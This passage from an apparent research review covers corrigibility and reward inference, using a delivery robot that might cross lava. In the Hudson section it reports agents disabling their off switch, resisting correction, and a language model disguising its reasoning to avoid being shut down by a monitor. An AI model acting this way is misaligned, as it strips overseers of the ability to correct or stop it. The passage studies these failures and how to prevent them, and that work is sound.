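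Always waiting can be bad for the operator. If the delivery robot's operator errs half the time, waiting is worth $5.62 - 7.19 = -1.57$ points, and she would be better off if the robot switched itself off. Nayebi proves that if the operator stops the agent whenever stopping looks better to her, and shutdown itself does no harm on average, then the agent does her no net harm on average.

When the agent must learn the scores, the chance of a violation stays below a limit proportional to the errors in learning and planning. For a single decision, this limit depends on the largest error across all possible situations, including those missing from the training data. Another theorem extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever disobey, but checking a limited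 number of steps is feasible.

Benavoli and colleagues also give the shutdown instruction priority, but they make it infinitely more important than the task, so the task's value needs no upper limit. The robot prefers to shut down only when the operator asks it to, because an unconditional preference would give it a reason to get itself shut down.

### Scoring actions as if the agent had refused

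Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, modifies the reward so that the agent gains nothing by preventing a correction. The agent first gets a free way to refuse shutdown requests and other changes to its goal. Each action then earns the total reward it would lead to if the agent refused, even when it accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting. In symbols, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

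$$R_C(s,a) = Q(s,a,\text{refuse}) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent accepts}],$$

where $Q$ is the expected total reward under the original goal and $\delta$ is the bonus. The agent maximises only this immediate score, so it has no reason to protect its ability to earn rewards later.

Suppose the delivery robot is certain, perhaps wrongly, that the operator doesn't mind lava. There is a 50% chance that she will ask it to stop on the way, and stopping is worth 0. It could spend one extra step disabling the switch. With a bonus of 0.1, its options are worth:

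| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cross, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Cross, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch, then cross and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, then cross and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the transformed goal, the robot leaves the switch alone and stops if she asks it to. It doesn't try to provoke a request, because the bonus is the same whether or not she makes one.

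Hudson proves that the transformation makes nearly any goal corrigible, and that the agent performs as well as under the original goal until the first request arrives. Both results require that the original goal not include its own survival, and the performance result also requires that an action have the same effects whichever goal the agent holds internally. In small grid worlds, agents trained in the standard way avoided correction, while agents with transformed goals accepted it. Describing the transformed goal in a language model's prompt sharply reduced how often the model disguised its reasoning to keep a monitor from shutting it down.

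The agent needs accurate predictions of what would happen if it refused, and disabling the switch must leave it at least slightly worse off. If disabling the switch earned the agent a point, it would do so under the transformed goal too. Carey found this weakness in making an agent indifferent to shutdown, so builders would have to design the switch to be useless for anything else.

Hudson's method doesn't require the robot to have the right candidates, prior or response model, so it answers Carey's objection better than more uncertainty would. But it doesn't improve the robot's choice of route. The robot in the table still heads for the lava, and the operator has to notice in time to stop it. A builder could therefore use both approaches. The knowledge state would guide the robot's routes and questions, and a transformed version of the resulting average reward would make it stop on request.

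## Wrong models of the operator, and how to test for them

A robot that stops on request still chooses its routes based on its knowledge state, and every update to that state depends on the response model. If the model is wrong about how the operator answers, the robot can misinterpret good evidence or become certain because of the operator's mistake.

### One answer under three response models

Before the operator compared the two deployment routes, the delivery robot gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.438, 0.438 and 0.124. Suppose B is true, so she minds lava. The table shows how her answer changes the probability of B under the Bradley-Terry model with two values of β and under Boutilier's model with a fixed error rate.

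| Response model | B if she prefers the way round | B if she prefers crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, β = 1 | 0.98 | About 4 in a trillion |
| Bradley-Terry, β = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| One answer in ten is wrong | 0.88 | 0.08 |

The last column shows what happens if she taps the wrong route by accident. The robot crosses whenever B's probability is below about 0.13, so it would cross under all three models. But the mistake is much easier to undo under some models than others. With β = 0.1, one correct answer raises B to 0.17, and the robot goes round again. With the fixed error rate, one correct answer takes B back to 0.44. With β = 1, undoing the mistake would take seven correct answers in a row.

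The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people almost never make large mistakes. That is reasonable for errors of judgement, but a finger can slip just as easily when 26 points are at stake as when one is. Lowering β allows for slips, but the robot also learns less from correct answers. The fixed error rate works better in this example, although it ignores that people find close choices harder.

β also has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. A builder who leaves β at 1 has therefore made an assumption about the operator, perhaps without noticing.

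### Misjudging how reliable the operator is

Many systems leave β at 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this matters. Its experiments used small grid worlds in which the reward depended on the colour of each cell, and the robot considered 1,000 candidate rewards. In a calibration round, a simulated operator pursued four reward functions that the robot knew, and gave five pieces of feedback on each. The robot picked the β that made this feedback most probable, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

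When the operator was very unreliable, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true β. Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by showing that if the operator picks an option worth $\Delta$ points less than the best one, the likelihood of her true reward is at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. For a slip on the lava question, $\Delta$ is 26, so the bound is 0.07 with β = 0.1 and about 5 in a trillion with β = 1. But if she never makes mistakes, her true reward remains among the best-fitting candidates at any β. They therefore recommend guessing a low β when there is no good estimate.

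This advice works better for interpreting answers than for choosing questions. In one test, the simulated operator was much more reliable at comparisons (β = 10) than at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both chose worse questions, because it underrated what it could learn from a comparison.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that the most informative kind of feedback depends on β, even when β is the same for every kind. Demonstrations are more informative than comparisons if the operator is reliable, but less informative if she isn't. An unreliable demonstrator can produce any of a huge number of uninformative trajectories, whereas the robot chooses both options in a comparison. Starting with demonstrations and moving to comparisons later, which worked best in Jeon and colleagues' simulations, is therefore a poor default for an operator who finds demonstrating hard.

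### Misjudging what she could have chosen

The response model also needs the set of options the operator was choosing from. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the way round the lava and she has to get across, so she drives over the lava. If the robot knows about the tree, it learns nothing from this, because she had only one route. If its map doesn't show the tree, it assumes that she rejected the way round, and with β = 1 it becomes almost certain that she doesn't mind lava.

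*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper bag next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

They measured the damage in four simulated grids with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on her own list of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different list. Regret here is the true reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that had the correct list:

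| Error in the robot's list | Where the best option was | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some of her options | On both lists | 0.04 |
| Added options she didn't have | On both lists | −0.04 |
| Left some out and added others | On both lists | −0.001 |
| Added options she didn't have | Only on the robot's list | 0.228 |
| Left some out and added others | Only on the robot's list | 2.059 |

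A negative number means the wrong list happened to help. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most errors made no difference to the robot's route. A few were very harmful, with regret as high as 24.7. The worst inferences occurred when the person had only bad routes to choose from and the robot's list contained nothing worse than the one she picked. The robot then concluded that she wanted long routes with a lot of lava, when she wanted the opposite.

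Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of the person's options, because the largest losses occurred when the list also left some of them out. But a generous list can do harm too. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which were long or crossed lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This one false assumption led to a regret of 0.666. A person who does something that isn't on the robot's list is easier to deal with, because the robot can recognise that its list is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

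### Bias and teaching

Random mistakes tend to average out over many answers if β is about right, but a systematic bias doesn't, because the operator makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose there is also a four-step path along the edge of the lava, where a cart slides onto the lava 30% of the time. Under B, this path is worth $12 - 4 - 0.3 \times 30 = -1$ point on average, compared with 6 for the way round. But the operator thinks carts slide only 1% of the time, so she values the path at 7.7 points and, with β = 1, takes it on about 85% of her trips. A robot that assumes she knows the real risk will lower the probability of B from 0.438 to less than 0.001 after a single trip along the edge, and each further trip there will make it more certain that B is false. If it knew what she believed, one such trip would lower the probability only to about 0.43.

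Fitting β can compensate for some biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated operators who cared too little about later rewards, paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, or overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A fitted β reduced regret for the first two biases, though regret often stayed higher than for a robot that knew the exact bias. It didn't help with the third, optimism. An optimist's behaviour didn't resemble random error around the best action, and the β that fitted it best varied between reward functions.

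A theoretical result supports this. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that a robot that assumes this kind of noisy choice is sure to learn the right policies from unlimited data only if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often, which the driver on the lava's edge does not do.

A robot may also fail to recognise that the operator is acting to teach it, an error that Freedman and colleagues list among those other researchers have studied. She might drive up to the lava, stop, and turn back to show that the robot should avoid it. A robot that assumes she is only making a delivery will see wasted steps, and may infer that she likes being near lava.

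### How much a small modelling error matters

No response model will be exactly right, and even a nearly correct one can lead the robot to infer a very wrong reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for continuous actions, such as the angle of a joystick. For any set of demonstrations, there can be a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes in every state, but whose true reward is very far from the one the robot infers.

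The construction changes only the probabilities of the exact actions in the data. Any single angle has a negligible share of the total probability, so even multiplying that share by a billion barely changes the person's overall behaviour. But the change completely alters which reward best explains those demonstrations. Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match the data so precisely, and Hong and colleagues don't expect this in practice.

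They also prove a more encouraging result. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's actual policy and $\tilde\pi$ the policy that the robot assumes. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The right-hand side measures how much the two policies differ in the states the person visits. The left-hand side is a squared error, so cutting this difference to a quarter halves the bound on the typical error in the reward.

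The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this fails. The proof also assumes that the data single out one true reward. Training on dirt and grass can't distinguish A from B, so the bound doesn't apply to the lava example.

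In simulations, the reward error grew gradually with the error in the model of the demonstrator. The biased demonstrators included some who underestimated how often they would move in the wrong direction, others who were short-sighted, and others still learning to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. Each reward function had only one unknown number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. A robot that has to separate 20 weights could be much more sensitive to these errors.

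### Why behaviour alone is not enough

It might seem that a robot could avoid these problems by learning the response model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both. They call the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour a planner. The robot sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. An operator who always goes round the lava could be any of these:

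| Her reward function | Her planner |
|---|---|
| Going round is good | Picks the best action |
| Going round is bad | Picks the worst action |
| Nothing matters | Goes round regardless |

The robot could resolve the ambiguity between A and B by watching her on a map with lava, but more environments don't resolve this one. Questions don't help either, because an operator who always picks the worst option would also answer every comparison backwards. In the usual response model, answers depend only on the product of β and the reward, so a reward $r$ with β = 1 predicts exactly the same answers as $-r$ with β = −1. Builders assume that β is positive, and the operator's answers can't confirm it.

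Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the combinations in the table, because they are about as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Any combination that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The combinations in the table add only a few lines to that description.

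A realistic account of a person is probably much longer than the degenerate explanations, because it has to specify the size of each of her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the degenerate explanations. Even if it didn't, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from its opposite.

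The claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Their measure also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is very short.

A robot can get around the result by making what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. One option is to assume that the operator is noisily rational, but this rules out bias. Another is to start from noisy rationality and adjust the model of how the operator plans to fit the observed behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration round assumes instead that people pursue the reward function they are given.

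### Learning the link from examples

Schwarzer and colleagues extend this idea with Supervised Reward Inference. This method trains a neural network on many tasks with known rewards to predict the reward directly from the behaviour, without a response model.

For each training task, the method needs two kinds of data:

- Examples of how people behave when they want that task done. These can be poor demonstrations, or even gestures.
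- A sample of states labelled with their true rewards. These don't have to be states that appear in the demonstrations.

One part of the network summarises the behaviour as a list of numbers, and another combines this summary with a state to predict that state's reward. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions. For a new task, the network needs only the behaviour, and the robot then plans with the predicted rewards.

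Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the predictions approach the average reward given the behaviour, and the resulting policy is as good as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, that the labelled states cover everywhere the robot might go, and that new operators behave like those in the training data. The known rewards take the place of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

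They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks. Each task had 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states, or 12.8 million labels in total. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the demonstrations only showed reaching towards the target, without touching the object. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the target, the method scored 0.82 and an agent trained on the true reward scored 0.90. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less.

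The amount of data needed depends on the task. These scores are for demonstrations that circled around the wrong position:

| Training data | Reaching a target | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.90 |

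The method also recovered nearly all the available reward on an earlier grid-world benchmark, where it trained on 5,000 examples, each pairing a policy with its reward.

It failed mainly when the trained agent reached states that the labelled ones didn't cover, where the predicted reward was sometimes wrong in ways the agent could exploit. For the delivery robot, somebody would have to label states that contain lava, but Alice's original problem was that nobody had thought of lava. The network also predicts only an average reward, so a robot that uses it can't tell when to plan cautiously or ask a question.

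All the demonstrations came from scripts, and a simulator supplied the rewards. With real people, a researcher would have to know what each of them wanted, or ask them to pursue a reward chosen in advance.

### Testing regret and predictions

The most direct test for these failures is to measure regret in environments that the robot hasn't seen. If the delivery robot wrongly settles on A when B is true, its regret is zero on every map of dirt and grass but 26 on the map with lava, so the choice of test maps matters as much as the number of tests. The results should include the worst cases as well as the average, since Freedman and colleagues found a median regret of zero even for the most harmful kind of error.

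Measuring regret requires knowing the true reward. This is easy with a simulated operator, but researchers usually have to tell a real operator which goal to pursue.

Predicting held-back answers doesn't have this problem. The builder sets aside some of the operator's answers, trains the robot on the rest, and checks what probability it assigned to each held-back answer. The usual score is the average logarithm of these probabilities, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. An answer to which the robot assigned 98% scores −0.02, and one to which it assigned 2% scores −3.9. With β = 1, a single slip on the lava question would score −26, so it would stand out even among hundreds of answers.

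This test can reveal a bad β or a badly shaped response model, but it can't show that the inferred reward is right. The operator who underestimates the risk of sliding will also drive along the edge in the held-back data, as the robot predicts. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even opposite rewards can predict the same behaviour equally well. Zhou and Biyik also found, in simulated control tasks, that better predictions don't guarantee better behaviour.

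### Calibration and confident errors

A robot is well calibrated if the things it considers 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The builder sorts the predictions into groups with similar probabilities, then compares the average prediction in each group with how often the event actually happened:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\big|,$$

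where $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions are in group $m$. If the robot is 98% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 90 of them right, the error is 0.08.

Good calibration isn't enough by itself. If the builder counts each comparison in both orders, a robot that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are uninformative. Calibration is also an average over the test cases, so good calibration on dirt and grass is no evidence of good calibration on lava.

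*RewardUQ* (2026) therefore combines calibration with a count of confident errors in the reward models used to train language models. Each reward model scores two replies and gives an interval around each score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals don't overlap. If $T$ predictions are right and $F$ are wrong, and $T_c$ and $F_c$ of these are confident, the ranking score is

$$\frac{T_c}{T+\alpha F} - \frac{F_c}{F+\alpha T}.$$

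A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to overall accuracy, and the main comparison uses 0.2. A model that gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right, 400 of them confidently, and is confident in 20 of its 200 errors scores 0.42. If it were confident in 100 of those errors, its score would fall to 0.20.

The paper compares four ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model, an ensemble of lightly retrained language models, repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off, and a Laplace approximation for the last layer. The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and tested them on a separate benchmark.

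The Laplace approximation had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three datasets. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. Improvements diminished as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. Every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1 on the two models examined in detail.

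These tests don't show whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better-behaved language models, because the researchers didn't train any with these rewards. They left this out deliberately, to separate the quality of the estimates from the effects of further training.

The ranking score also counts all confident errors equally. For the delivery robot, being wrong about lava is much worse than being wrong about two nearly equal dirt paths. A builder should therefore sort confident errors by regret and examine the worst ones individually. Anything they have in common, such as a kind of terrain or a way of phrasing the question, may reveal what the response model is missing.

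### Simulated and real operators

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated operators, and many of them answer by the formula the agent assumes. Zhou and Biyik's main experiments, for example, drew the simulated answers from the Bradley-Terry model that their method uses. Such experiments can show that an algorithm learns efficiently when its assumptions are true, but not what happens when the response model is wrong. A simulated operator with β = 1 who minds lava would practically never give the one answer that misleads the robot so badly. But if real operators answer wrongly one time in fifty, about one robot in fifty would end up wrongly certain after its first question.

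In more demanding simulations, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their assistant a model of the user that differed from the simulated user it was talking to, and also tested it with an inattentive user. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic quality score in 41 of 57. But language models played both the user and the assistant's model of the user, so the two may behave alike in ways that people don't. The researchers call testing with real users an important next step.

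In studies with people, errors have depended on the task and the controls. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions in a grid world, with deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so fitting β made little difference there. Fitting β clearly helped with the demonstrations, and it helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

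Hong and colleagues collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. The people tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off-centre. A robot that assumed near-perfect piloting misjudged where they wanted to land. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to the imitation network, the error fell steadily. This supports the idea that better models of people lead to better rewards. However, the imitation network also generated the behaviour the robot interpreted, so the best model in the test was correct by construction.

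In both small studies, as in Ratner and colleagues' larger one, the researchers decided what the participants should want. A real operator may be unsure what she wants or change her mind while answering, and studies of this kind can't show how well a robot would cope with that.
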